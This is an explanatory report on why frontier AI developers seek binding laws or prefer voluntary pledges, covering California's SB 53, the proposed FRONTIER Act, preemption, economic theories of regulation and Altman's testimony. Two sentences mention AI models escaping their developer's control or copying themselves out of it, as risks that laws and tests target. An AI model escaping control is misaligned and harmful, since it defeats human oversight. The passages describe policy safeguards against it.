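# Why some AI companies seek binding rules and others prefer voluntary commitments

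## Voluntary commitments, binding rules and the steps between them

Since 2023, the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models have disagreed publicly about who should set the rules for that work. Some have asked legislators for laws, while others have preferred voluntary commitments that they write themselves and can revise. Several have done both, depending on the year and the bill. The debate has taken place mostly in the United States, where California, New York and Illinois acted first and Congress had passed no statute on these models by early December 2026.

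A voluntary commitment is a public promise a company makes about its own conduct. The company can change it, and no regulator can enforce it as a rule. A binding rule is a duty set by statute or regulation, with a penalty for breaking it. The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable models. Legislators usually identify them by revenue, spending or training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to make a model. California's frontier AI law, *SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of models made with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

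### The companies

According to Fast Company Middle East's *Where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and other AI giants stand on regulation*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pushes hardest for regulation. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has long welcomed regulation in general, but its position has become less clear. Google's DeepMind laboratory builds the Gemini models, and its head, Demis Hassabis, has called for a US-led watchdog. Microsoft, which sells AI through its cloud and office software and was an early investor in OpenAI, mostly asks for clearer rules. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became known in AI for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It pays for campaigns against state AI laws. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has fought state laws in court but showed an early model to federal officials.

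Two smaller rivals, Cohere and Mistral, matter because rules written for the largest companies may not apply to them. Cohere, based in Toronto, sells models to businesses, and Mistral, based in Paris, releases many of its models with open weights. Nvidia designs most of the chips the others use to train their models, so it has a stake in any rule that slows the building of large models.

### From pledge to release-blocking power

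The weakest arrangement is a pledge that nobody enforces. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House to test models for security risks before release. No official could fine a company for skipping the tests. A company has reason to keep such a promise because of pressure from customers and staff and concern for its reputation. If it lies about its practices, it can also be held liable under the general law against deceiving consumers.

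A pledge gains some weight when a government does the testing. In the United States, this is the role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that CAISI exists by decision of the Commerce Secretary, not by statute. In late spring 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. A company can still decline a review, or release its model after a bad one. But a review gives officials their own measurements, and voluntary testing can be the first stage of firmer requirements. Hassabis's plan, as summarized in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, starts with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become conditions for selling a model at all.

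The next step is a law that requires a developer to publish a safety plan. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing its procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes its developer's control. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The developer largely decides what goes into the plan. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to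 explain whether and how they manage these risks.

An independent auditor can check whether a company followed its plan or whether the plan was any good. A company that follows a weak plan must pass the first check. SB 53 requires neither. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier California proposals would have included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require both checks. Large developers would hire an auditor each year to test compliance with their own plans. The very largest would also hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk.

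The top step is release-blocking power, the legal authority of a government body or court to stop or reverse a release. Under a licence, the developer must wait until an official approves the model, whereas under a stop order it may go ahead until an official forbids it. The FRONTIER Act takes the second approach. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and defying the suspension could bring fines of up to $10 million a day.

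Axios counted two occasions in the summer of 2026 when the federal government improvised without such a statute, restricting or delaying access first to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A blocking statute can limit the government as well as the company. Under the bill, orders would expire after 45 or 90 days, the Secretary would have to justify them at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and no federal official could restrict a model on the same ground by any other route. A developer that has already faced an improvised intervention might reasonably prefer this process.

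### How a company's own promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 also makes large developers' own safety commitments legally enforceable. The California Legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The statute therefore requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish such a framework. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General may sue.

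Suppose a company's plan promises outside testers two weeks with every new model, but the company gives them two days to save time. In 2025 that would have led to some bad press. Since the law took effect on 1 January 2026, the state can penalize the company for breaking a commitment it wrote itself.

A developer can change its plan at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore prohibits a company from quietly ignoring a promise but lets it withdraw the promise openly. It may also encourage companies to write vague plans, because precise promises are easier to break. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this leeway by having a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for every framework.

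California's incident reporting rules contain a second, less noticed way for voluntary guidance to become binding. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, or even a federal guidance document, as an acceptable substitute for the state's own requirements. A developer that chooses to follow the substitute and then falls short of it violates California law, even if the substitute is guidance that is not binding at the federal level.

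### The main instruments, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Seven companies give the White House voluntary commitments on testing and security.
- October 2023: President Biden orders developers to report very large training runs and safety-test results to the government. President Trump revokes the order in January 2025.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies pledge at the Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks.
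- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI agree to let the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test their models.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047, a stricter version of the later SB 53, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it.
- July 2025: The US Senate strikes a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.
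- July 2025: The European Commission publishes a code of practice that companies may sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- November 2025: Republicans in Congress try again to block enforcement of state AI laws, a move reported by Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers' safety plans and incidents.
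- March 2026: The White House publishes a framework asking Congress to override state laws on AI development.
- Late spring 2026: Illinois legislators pass SB 315, a frontier safety bill.
- Late spring 2026: President Trump orders the voluntary federal reviews.
- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, release a draft Great American AI Act.
- 23 July 2026: The two introduce the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, and the House refers it to committee.
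- 19 November 2026: Trahan releases a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow.

### Preemption

Half of the entries since mid-2025 concern preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme, Congress can set a minimum standard and let states require more, or it can bar states from regulating the subject at all. States also override local laws. SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

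Proposals to override state AI laws differ in which laws they cover, how long they last, and what would replace those laws. The June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years while sparing laws on AI use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could apply to all three state frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws with no end date, but only on disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. States would keep their laws on children's safety, consumer protection and the use of AI. The White House framework of March 2026 would go further and keep states out of AI development altogether, calling it "an inherently interstate phenomenon," as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate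 Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The moratorium that failed in 2025 would have gone furthest, barring state rules for a decade without putting any federal safety duty on frontier developers.

Companies that say "we support a federal standard" may want very different things. One may want a strong law because it would bind every rival at once, including those that would never sign a pledge, and would replace improvised intervention with a procedure. Another may want a weak law that writes its existing practices into statute and takes pressure off Congress to ask for more. A third may accept new duties only to get a clause that preempts state laws. All three could sign the same letter. To tell them apart, one has to ask whether each company would still support the duties without the preemption clause, and the clause without the duties.

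The sponsors justify preemption by arguing that developers need one rule, not a patchwork of state laws. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters warns of a "fifty-state patchwork". In mid-2026 three states had frontier safety laws, so the argument rests on laws that other states might pass later. Not everyone accepts that strong duties must come with broad preemption. An Institute for Law & AI commentary on the June draft argued for narrower preemption with somewhat stronger federal powers. Preemption also met resistance from the right, where Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter".

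### What counts as support

Companies and reporters use "support" for several positions. A company *endorses* a bill when it publicly backs the text as written, before the bill's fate is decided. A company that would *support if amended* names changes as a condition. That position can be close to endorsing if the company wants a longer reporting deadline, or close to opposing if it wants the penalties removed. A *neutral* company takes no side, often because legislators have already made the amendments it cared about. A company *opposes* a bill when it asks legislators or a governor to stop it.

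The hardest position to interpret is that of a company that stays *silent while a trade group opposes* a bill. The company pays dues to an association that lobbies against the bill but keeps its own name off the letter. This is weak evidence of opposition, since companies join associations for many reasons and can lose arguments inside them. The evidence is weaker still if the company publicly breaks with the group. Timing matters for all of these positions, and praise for a bill after the governor has signed it is little evidence of support.

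### Evidence, and how hard it is to fake

A company's position on a bill generally reveals more when the bill would add more to what the company already does, and when the statement is more likely to affect the result. General calls for regulation, such as those a chief executive makes in an essay or a hearing, are the weakest evidence by this measure because they don't commit the company to any particular text. Comment filings, the written answers that companies send when a government asks for views, are somewhat better because they contain specific requests that readers can compare with the speeches. A position on a bill's actual wording is better still, since legislators can use it at once. Even so, a developer that had already published a safety framework gave up little by endorsing a law that required one.

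Political spending is harder to fake than public statements, but easier to misread as evidence of a company's position. According to Fast Company Middle East, Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The same article describes a $100 million political committee opposed to AI regulation, launched by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It is debatable whether his involvement represents OpenAI's position. Federal lobbying disclosures are also hard to interpret, because companies must list the subjects and bills they lobbied on but not which side they took.

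Companies give up the most through their conduct. A company that gives testers real access or holds back a finished model loses time and sales. But conduct can also have a commercial motive, and a law can make it uninformative. Until the end of 2025, a large developer that published a safety plan showed some willingness to be held to it. Since then, California has required the plan, so publishing one shows only that the company obeys the law.

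## Theories of why a company would ask to be regulated, or prefer a pledge

A company's speeches, filings and spending are evidence of its motive only where different motives would have led to different behaviour. Economists and political scientists worked out most of the possible motives decades before large AI models existed, mainly by studying railways, oil refiners, power plants and loggers. Their theories differ on who gains from a rule, and so on which clauses of a bill a company should fight for.

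### Regulation as something an industry acquires

Many economists once assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. George Stigler, of the University of Chicago, came to doubt this after he and Claire Friedland studied electric utilities and found no evidence that regulation had lowered consumers' prices. ProMarket (2022), a publication of the university's Stigler Center, recounts this history. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler proposed that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, and that the rules operate mainly for its benefit.

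Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which companies lack. An industry can use that power to get a subsidy, keep out new rivals, handicap substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought that keeping out rivals was usually worth more than cash. American oil refiners, for instance, sought import quotas instead of a direct payment. A payment would have attracted new refiners, who would have taken a share of it, whereas a quota kept the benefit with existing firms. He also pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. A licence to release AI models could work the same way if officials granted it easily to established developers and slowly to newcomers.

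Stigler also showed how private interests can shape a rule with a respectable public purpose. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, and heavy trucks do damage roads. But trucks were also taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that competed with trains by serving two or more railway stations, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Comparing the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks and where longer rail hauls gave the railways less to fear from them. Limits were also looser where roads were better, so private interests were not the only influence.

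Stigler listed reasons why an industry gets less from regulation than it hopes for. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the smallest refiners received the largest oil quotas relative to their size. Official procedure is slow and costly. One study he cited found that federal reviews made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 percent more expensive than gas sold within a state. Regulation also gives outsiders a say, such as the small towns that wanted their own television channels. An AI company that asks for a regulator likewise invites its rivals and critics to lobby that regulator.

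How widely the theory applies is also in dispute. Stigler tested part of it on occupational licensing, and more than half of his estimated effects were not statistically significant. An essay in ProMarket calls the "as a rule" claim false, "a kind of fairy tale", but would accept a version limited to some important cases. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the 1971 paper never uses the term "regulatory capture", now a common label for its argument.

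In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the argument to technology and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. The benefits of a badly designed rule go to a few large firms, while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else. Firms can get such a rule only if the public is too scattered to fight back, and Stigler thought organized opposition could weaken, delay or prevent a rule. AI rules face well-organized opposition, since some of the industry's richest companies and investors are campaigning against rules that others support. The industry as a whole is therefore unlikely to have secured these laws for itself, though one part of it may be using them against another.

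### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains how a firm can profit from a burden that it also bears. A firm that cuts prices to ruin its competitors loses money until they fail. If it raises their costs instead, they cut output, the market price rises, and it profits immediately, even if nobody goes out of business. The paper's example is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals at almost no cost to a firm that already meets it.

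Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. When the burden leaves customers' demand unchanged, this happens if

(rise in rivals' marginal cost) ÷ (rise in the leader's average cost) > 1 + *e* ÷ [(1 − *s*) × *f*]

where *e* measures how strongly customers respond to price, *f* measures how strongly the small firms' output responds to price, and *s* is the leader's market share. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of the market, *e* is 0.5 and *f* is 1. The right-hand side is then 2.25. A rule that adds $9 to the rivals' marginal cost raises the price by $4, and the leader profits if its own average cost goes up by less than that. With 80 percent of the market, the leader would need a ratio above 3.5, because the remaining competitors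 are too small for their costs to move the price much. The strategy also weakens when customers can easily stop buying.

### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Many duties in AI safety bills, such as writing a safety plan, testing a model and hiring an auditor, do not depend on a developer's sales. If a law cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10 percent for one earning $200 million. This is the usual argument that safety rules are a regulatory moat, meaning they protect established firms because rivals find it harder to comply.

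The percentages alone do not show that the large company gains. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt with costs that vary with output. A purely fixed cost does not change marginal cost, so a small firm that stays in business has no reason to produce less, and the price does not change. The large company therefore gains only if the cost drives a competitor out or discourages a new one from entering.

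If the small company makes a 15 percent profit, or $30 million, it pays the $20 million compliance cost, keeps $10 million and stays in business, and the large company has spent its own $20 million for nothing. If the small company's margin is 5 percent, the same cost turns a $10 million profit into a $10 million loss, and the company may close. The large company then still has to win enough of its rival's customers to recover its own compliance cost. If it keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs $80 million of the rival's $200 million in sales.

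If a rule costs each covered company $20 million but exempts those with revenue below $500 million, the advantage shifts from large companies to the exempt ones. The heaviest relative burden falls on companies just over the threshold. A developer with $500 million in revenue pays 4 percent of it, forty times the share that a company with $20 billion pays. A large developer that supports such a bill cannot be trying to burden the exempt start-ups, although it might still gain against mid-sized competitors. Actual bills set these thresholds in several ways, and the details determine which companies have a motive to support them.

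An exemption for smaller firms can also shrink over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a threshold based on the characteristics of today's most advanced models will cover many more models later, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. A company that wants regulation to hold back competitors could therefore accept an exemption now and wait. Its position on updating the threshold would reveal more about its motives than its support for having one.

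### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle joined the US government's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, expecting to teach regulators economics. He found that many already knew it, and that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would remove costly rules. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, written in 1983 when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the closures on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal liquor without competition. Politicians could use the Baptists' moral argument to justify the laws in public, and could also receive contributions from the bootleggers.

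Yandle's later essay *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* added that the two groups care about different parts of a law. A bootlegger wants legal sales banned on Sundays, but not drinking. Yandle therefore looked for signs of the bootleggers' influence in a law's details, such as rules that prescribe a particular technology instead of a result, and stricter limits on new plants than on existing ones. His best example was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive exhaust scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even those burning clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, because clean western coal had lost its advantage.

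A similar clause in an AI bill might mandate the testing method that one company already uses, or require approval for new models but not for those already on sale. A rule that set a required result and let each developer choose how to achieve it would be much less useful to an established company.

Yandle's theory is easy to overuse. He wrote that once someone has explained it, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be "everywhere". That breadth is a weakness as well as a strength, because almost every rule benefits somebody. Finding a company that profits from a law does not prove that the company sought the law for profit. It also does not show that the law is bad; scrubbers, for example, did clean the exhaust of plants that burned dirty coal.

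### Binding everyone

A company that isn't trying to handicap its rivals may still want a rule, because it wants to do something costly, such as testing its models thoroughly, and can't afford to unless its competitors do the same. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a model fully before release. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

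| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping, because skipping lets it reach customers sooner. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. Whatever B does, A does better by skipping, and the same is true for B. So both skip and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both tested.

A fine for skipping tests changes this if it is larger than 1. With a fine of 1.5, skipping is worth 2.5 against a rival that tests and 0.5 against a rival that skips, while testing is worth 3 and 1. Each company then does best by testing, whatever the other does. This assumes that officials catch every violation. If they catch one in four, the fine has to be above 4 to have the same effect, so a company with this motive should care about inspections as much as about the maximum penalty.

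A pledge leaves the payoffs in the table unchanged unless the company would lose more than 1 in customers, staff or reputation by breaking it. Developers could try to agree on standards among themselves, but competitors who coordinate run legal risks. Ball notes that even sharing safety information may break antitrust law, so a government or private intermediary would have to handle it.

A company gains most from a mandate when it already tests and its rival skips testing. Its payoff rises from 1 to 3, while the rival's falls from 4 to 3. If both had been skipping, each would gain only 1, rising from 2 to 3. So a developer that spends heavily on safety has a strong reason to ask for a law even if its leaders care only about money. It also has a reason to ask for one if its leaders want every company to be careful and theirs has been the only one paying for safety.

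A careful company may ask for a testing law because it wants every developer to test, or because it wants to raise its rivals' costs. These motives are hard to tell apart, since the law costs competitors money either way. One way to separate them is to imagine that the government offered to pay for small developers' tests. A company that wanted everyone to test would welcome the subsidy, while one that wanted its rivals to struggle would oppose it.

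The example also depends on which companies the law covers. If B is in a country where the fine does not apply, B keeps skipping the tests and A's payoff is 1. A company with this motive should then push for international rules or for limits on selling untested foreign models, or oppose a purely national mandate. The example also assumes that testing is worth its cost once everybody does it. If the tests were useless, a mandate would make both companies worse off.

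### Pledges that head off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why a company would restrain itself when no law requires it. Organizing and pressing for regulation takes consumers effort, and if an industry voluntarily does part of what they want, the remaining benefit of a law may no longer justify that effort. The paper compares this to a business discouraging a new competitor from entering its market. It also examines releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of how likely regulation was. Firms cut their releases where the threat was greater.

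A voluntary pledge can save a company money by making a law less likely to pass. Suppose a law would cost the company $100 million and has a 40 percent chance of passing, an expected cost of $40 million. If a pledge costing $5 million lowers that chance to 30 percent, the expected cost of the law falls by $10 million, and the company comes out $5 million ahead on average. At that price, any pledge that lowers the chance by more than five percentage points saves the company money on average.

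In the same example, if the law has only a 4 percent chance of passing, even a perfectly effective pledge saves at most $4 million and is not worth its price. If the law has a 90 percent chance and no pledge will change that much, the company should try to improve the text instead. Lobbying that halves the law's cost would be worth $45 million. A company could therefore move from pledges to supporting a statute, or let its pledges lapse, even if its leaders' beliefs about risk stay the same.

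A pledge can also benefit a company by delaying regulation. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the Review of Economic Studies, found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. For a company that discounts future costs at 10 percent a year, putting off a $100 million expense for two years is worth about $17 million, even if the eventual law is just as strict.

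Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether pledges reduce the demand for laws through experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. As Malhotra (2019) describes the design, the researchers first asked participants how strongly they supported strict measures such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then told them about a voluntary effort by companies and asked again. The effort was either deep, with 70 percent recycled content in the containers, or shallow, with 30 percent, and it covered either every company in the industry or only half of them.

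Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, most strongly when the whole industry took part. In simulations, the side in favour of regulation dominated in 68 percent of cases when there was no voluntary effort. That figure fell to 4 percent when every company made a deep commitment and to 16 percent when every company made a shallow one, so shallow commitments had most of the effect of deep ones. Malhotra concluded that industry-wide greenwashing may work, and suggested that outside bodies should check what companies actually do.

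These results explain why an industry would want as many signatures as possible on a pledge that requires little. Each company's decision to sign depends partly on how much its own signature lowers the chance of a law. Suppose five developers face the $100 million law, and a pledge by all five cuts its chance by ten points. If a pledge by only four cuts the chance by two points, a company that stays out saves $5 million but adds $8 million to its expected costs from the law, so it signs. If a pledge by four cuts the chance by eight points, a company that stays out adds only $2 million to those costs, so every company is tempted to let the others pay.

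The experiments measured opinions about packaging, which may not predict how legislators vote. AI safety is also harder for the public to judge than the recycled content of a bottle. Pledges meant to prevent regulation can even backfire. The main developers adopted safety frameworks before California required them, which showed that the requirement was workable and provided much of the model for it.

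A pledge may also earn a company lighter treatment from existing regulators. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied the 33/50 program, in which US regulators invited firms to reduce pollution voluntarily. They found that participants received less regulatory scrutiny afterwards, and that the prospect of this encouraged firms to join. An AI developer that gives government testers early access to its models might hope for similar treatment.

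### Rules that hurt a competitor more

In the model of raising rivals' costs, the largest firm has the advantage, but a small or mid-sized firm can also gain from a burdensome rule. Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) examines why a growing number of firms lobby for climate rules that raise their own costs. Supporters have included cement producers and oil companies such as BP and Shell. Kennard argues that such rules shift market share toward the firms that expect to adapt most cheaply, so what matters to a company is how its costs compare with its competitors'.

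Suppose a rule adds $1 to company A's cost per unit and $4 to company B's. If B passes on the full $4, A can raise its price by $2, earn an extra dollar on every sale and still undercut B. But if a foreign company C sells the same product and the rule does not apply to it, customers can switch to C, and A may be worse off than before. Kennard's model therefore includes both foreign and domestic competition.

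Yandle described a case in which a company that supported the rules bore part of their cost. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulators restricted logging in the Pacific Northwest to protect the northern spotted owl. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land and hired biologists to look for owls. The same protections closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, and lumber prices rose sharply. The Wall Street Journal reported that "owl-driven profits" helped the company earn $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, 81 percent more than a year earlier.

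He also saw this motive in Shell's decision to leave an industry group that opposed the Kyoto climate agreement. Environmental campaigners took credit for the change in 1998. Shell's chairman said the company was promoting natural gas in countries with large coal reserves, such as India and China. Gas emits less carbon than coal, so limits on carbon would have helped Shell sell it.

A company can also gain from strict limits on its own inventions, a possibility Rebecca Perlman examines in her 2020 work on agricultural chemicals. When the patent on an older pesticide expires, competitors can copy it and sell it for less. The inventor may then be better off if regulators restrict the old compound and farmers switch to a newer one that is still under patent. By the same reasoning, an AI company might support a safety standard that its latest model meets but older or freely copied models do not.

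The differences that matter most among AI developers are likely to be what they sell and what they own. A rule requiring companies to monitor how customers use their models is cheap to follow for a company that runs its models on its own servers, but may be impossible for one whose open-weight models run on other people's computers. A limit on computing power would hurt whichever company had planned to use the most. Under this theory, a small developer could therefore support strict rules and a very large one could oppose them.

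Differences in companies' costs don't easily explain sudden changes of position. Corporate support for climate policy grew quickly, while the relative costs of cutting emissions change slowly, so something else must have contributed. Similarly, if an AI company reverses its view of a bill within a few months and its products and costs have hardly changed, the explanation probably lies in the bill, the politics or the company's leadership.

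### One statute instead of many courts

Some companies may want a law mainly to reduce risk and legal uncertainty. A commentary published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argues that technology companies today often seek regulation for this reason, and cites the patchwork of state privacy bills as evidence. A company with this motive would support a clear rule that cost every company the same, because it does not need an advantage over its competitors.

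Yandle saw a related reason for industry to accept the federal environmental laws of the 1970s. Before those laws, people harmed by pollution could sue, and judges sometimes shut polluters down. Companies found those judges hard to predict. A federal standard gave companies operating nationally one set of rules. Environmental groups also had reason to like it, because lobbying Congress was easier than lobbying fifty state governments.

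The most direct form of this bargain is a law that limits lawsuits against companies that meet a standard. Under Ball's proposal, for example, private bodies authorized and overseen by the government would certify developers. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (private lawsuits for harm) when customers misused their models. Joining would be voluntary, so the arrangement falls between a pledge and a binding rule. A company that wanted it could honestly say it supported more oversight while also seeking less liability.

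The weakness of this explanation is that a new statute also creates legal uncertainty, with its own undefined terms, penalties and test cases. A company that has never lost a lawsuit over its models may reasonably prefer the courts it knows. The motive should be strongest in companies that already face serious claims or several conflicting state laws.

### Reputation and belief

A company may support a rule or sign a pledge to look responsible. Malhotra calls this a common explanation for voluntary restraint, because a good image helps a firm attract customers and employees. He adds that some evidence contradicts this, since consumers care much more about price than about corporate responsibility. The argument is more plausible for AI researchers, who are scarce and can choose their employer, and for business customers, who have to answer for the tools they buy. Reputation explains public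 gestures better than private ones, because arguing for a strict clause in a closed meeting does little for a company's image.

The last possibility is that the company's leaders mean what they say. They think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and are willing to lose money to make that less likely. Economists tend to be wary of this explanation because it can account for almost any behaviour. Yandle was less dismissive than his theory suggests. He wrote that "people and their ideas do make a difference" after watching a few determined officials change how federal agencies worked.

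A person who sincerely fears AI might still not support binding rules, because they also fear that legislators will write a bad law or that a strict national law will let less careful developers abroad take the lead. Dickinson argues that statutes written early for a new technology tend to lock in early designs, and that general law on fraud, injury and contracts can usually deal with new harms. Ball, who takes the risks of AI seriously, doubts that a central government regulator could adapt fast enough. A company leader could share any of these views and prefer pledges on principle, though that preference would also suit the company's finances.

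A company's belief in regulation is easiest to detect when it conflicts with the company's interests. If a developer supports a law that its competitors would find harder to obey, we cannot tell from that support whether its leaders are sincere or calculating. A commercial motive is harder to find if the developer supports letting officials stop its own next model, with no protection from lawsuits in return. Even that evidence is imperfect, since a company may support a clause it expects legislators to remove.

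### What each explanation predicts

Most companies probably act from several of these motives at once, and people inside one company may have different reasons for the same decision. The table shows what a company would do if it had only one motive. "Competitive advantage" here means gaining from a company's size and established position, while the row on costlier rules for competitors covers firms of any size.

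| Explanation | Size thresholds | Release-blocking power | Preemption | Liability | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive advantage | Low, or fixed so that more small firms fall under them over time | Favours licences for new models, with existing models exempt | Favours it if the federal rule is detailed and costly to meet | Prefers detailed rules to open-ended lawsuits | Supports a rule once its own compliance is cheap and before new rivals arrive |
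| Binding everyone | Set to cover every developer of comparable models, including foreign ones | Accepts it if it applies equally to rivals | Would accept the duties without it | Wants penalties larger than the gain from skipping safety work | Asks early, while it is paying for safety alone |
| Heading off a law | Prefers no statute, or one that covers few firms | Opposes it and offers voluntary testing | Wants it with few or no federal duties | Opposes new liability | Makes pledges when a law looks likely and drops them when the threat fades |
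| Costlier rules for competitors | Placed to catch particular rivals | Favours it where rivals' products are more exposed | Depends on whether state or federal rules hurt rivals more | Favours liability for harms that rivals' products are likelier to cause | Changes when its products or costs change |
| Legal certainty | Clear and stable, at almost any level | Accepts it with written criteria, deadlines and appeals | Treats it as a main goal | Seeks a safe harbour for companies that comply | Acts after lawsuits or conflicting state laws accumulate |
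| Reputation | Popular exemptions for small firms | Speaks in general terms and avoids specific powers | Backs "a federal standard" without details | Says little | Follows scandals and public opinion, and praises laws after they pass |
| Sincere belief about risk | Based on danger, even if that covers its own models and few others | Accepts it for its own models, unless it distrusts the officials | Resists it where it would weaken protection | Accepts responsibility for serious harm without asking for a trade | Steady through commercial changes, and shifts with evidence about risk |

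## What company leaders have said in testimony and essays

Speeches and essays are weak evidence of a company's position, but because they have dates, readers can check which powers a leader was willing to give a regulator at a given time and what had happened by the time the leader's view changed. These statements can't establish motive or show what a company's lobbyists request in private.

### Altman's change of position

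On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He wanted those standards to include tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control, and he wanted independent experts to audit compliance. Developers would have needed permission in advance, which is the strictest form of power to block a release.

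Two years later, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked Altman how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous".

Fast Company Middle East reports that Altman testified against approval before the same committee in June 2026, but the hearing was probably the one in 2025. Altman visited Congress in the first week of June 2026, but Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, mentions only meetings with congressional leaders.

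The mistake would matter little, because OpenAI put much the same view in writing that week. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, asked Congress to require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before public release. CAISI would recommend precautions, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

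This position is stricter than a pledge, since the test would be compulsory, but much weaker than the licence proposed in 2023. OpenAI argued that a new institution has to build expertise before it takes on more power, and that several sources of evaluation are better than a "single institutional gatekeeper". Both points are reasonable, but they were stronger in 2023, when the US AI Safety Institute did not yet exist and Altman still asked for a licensing agency.

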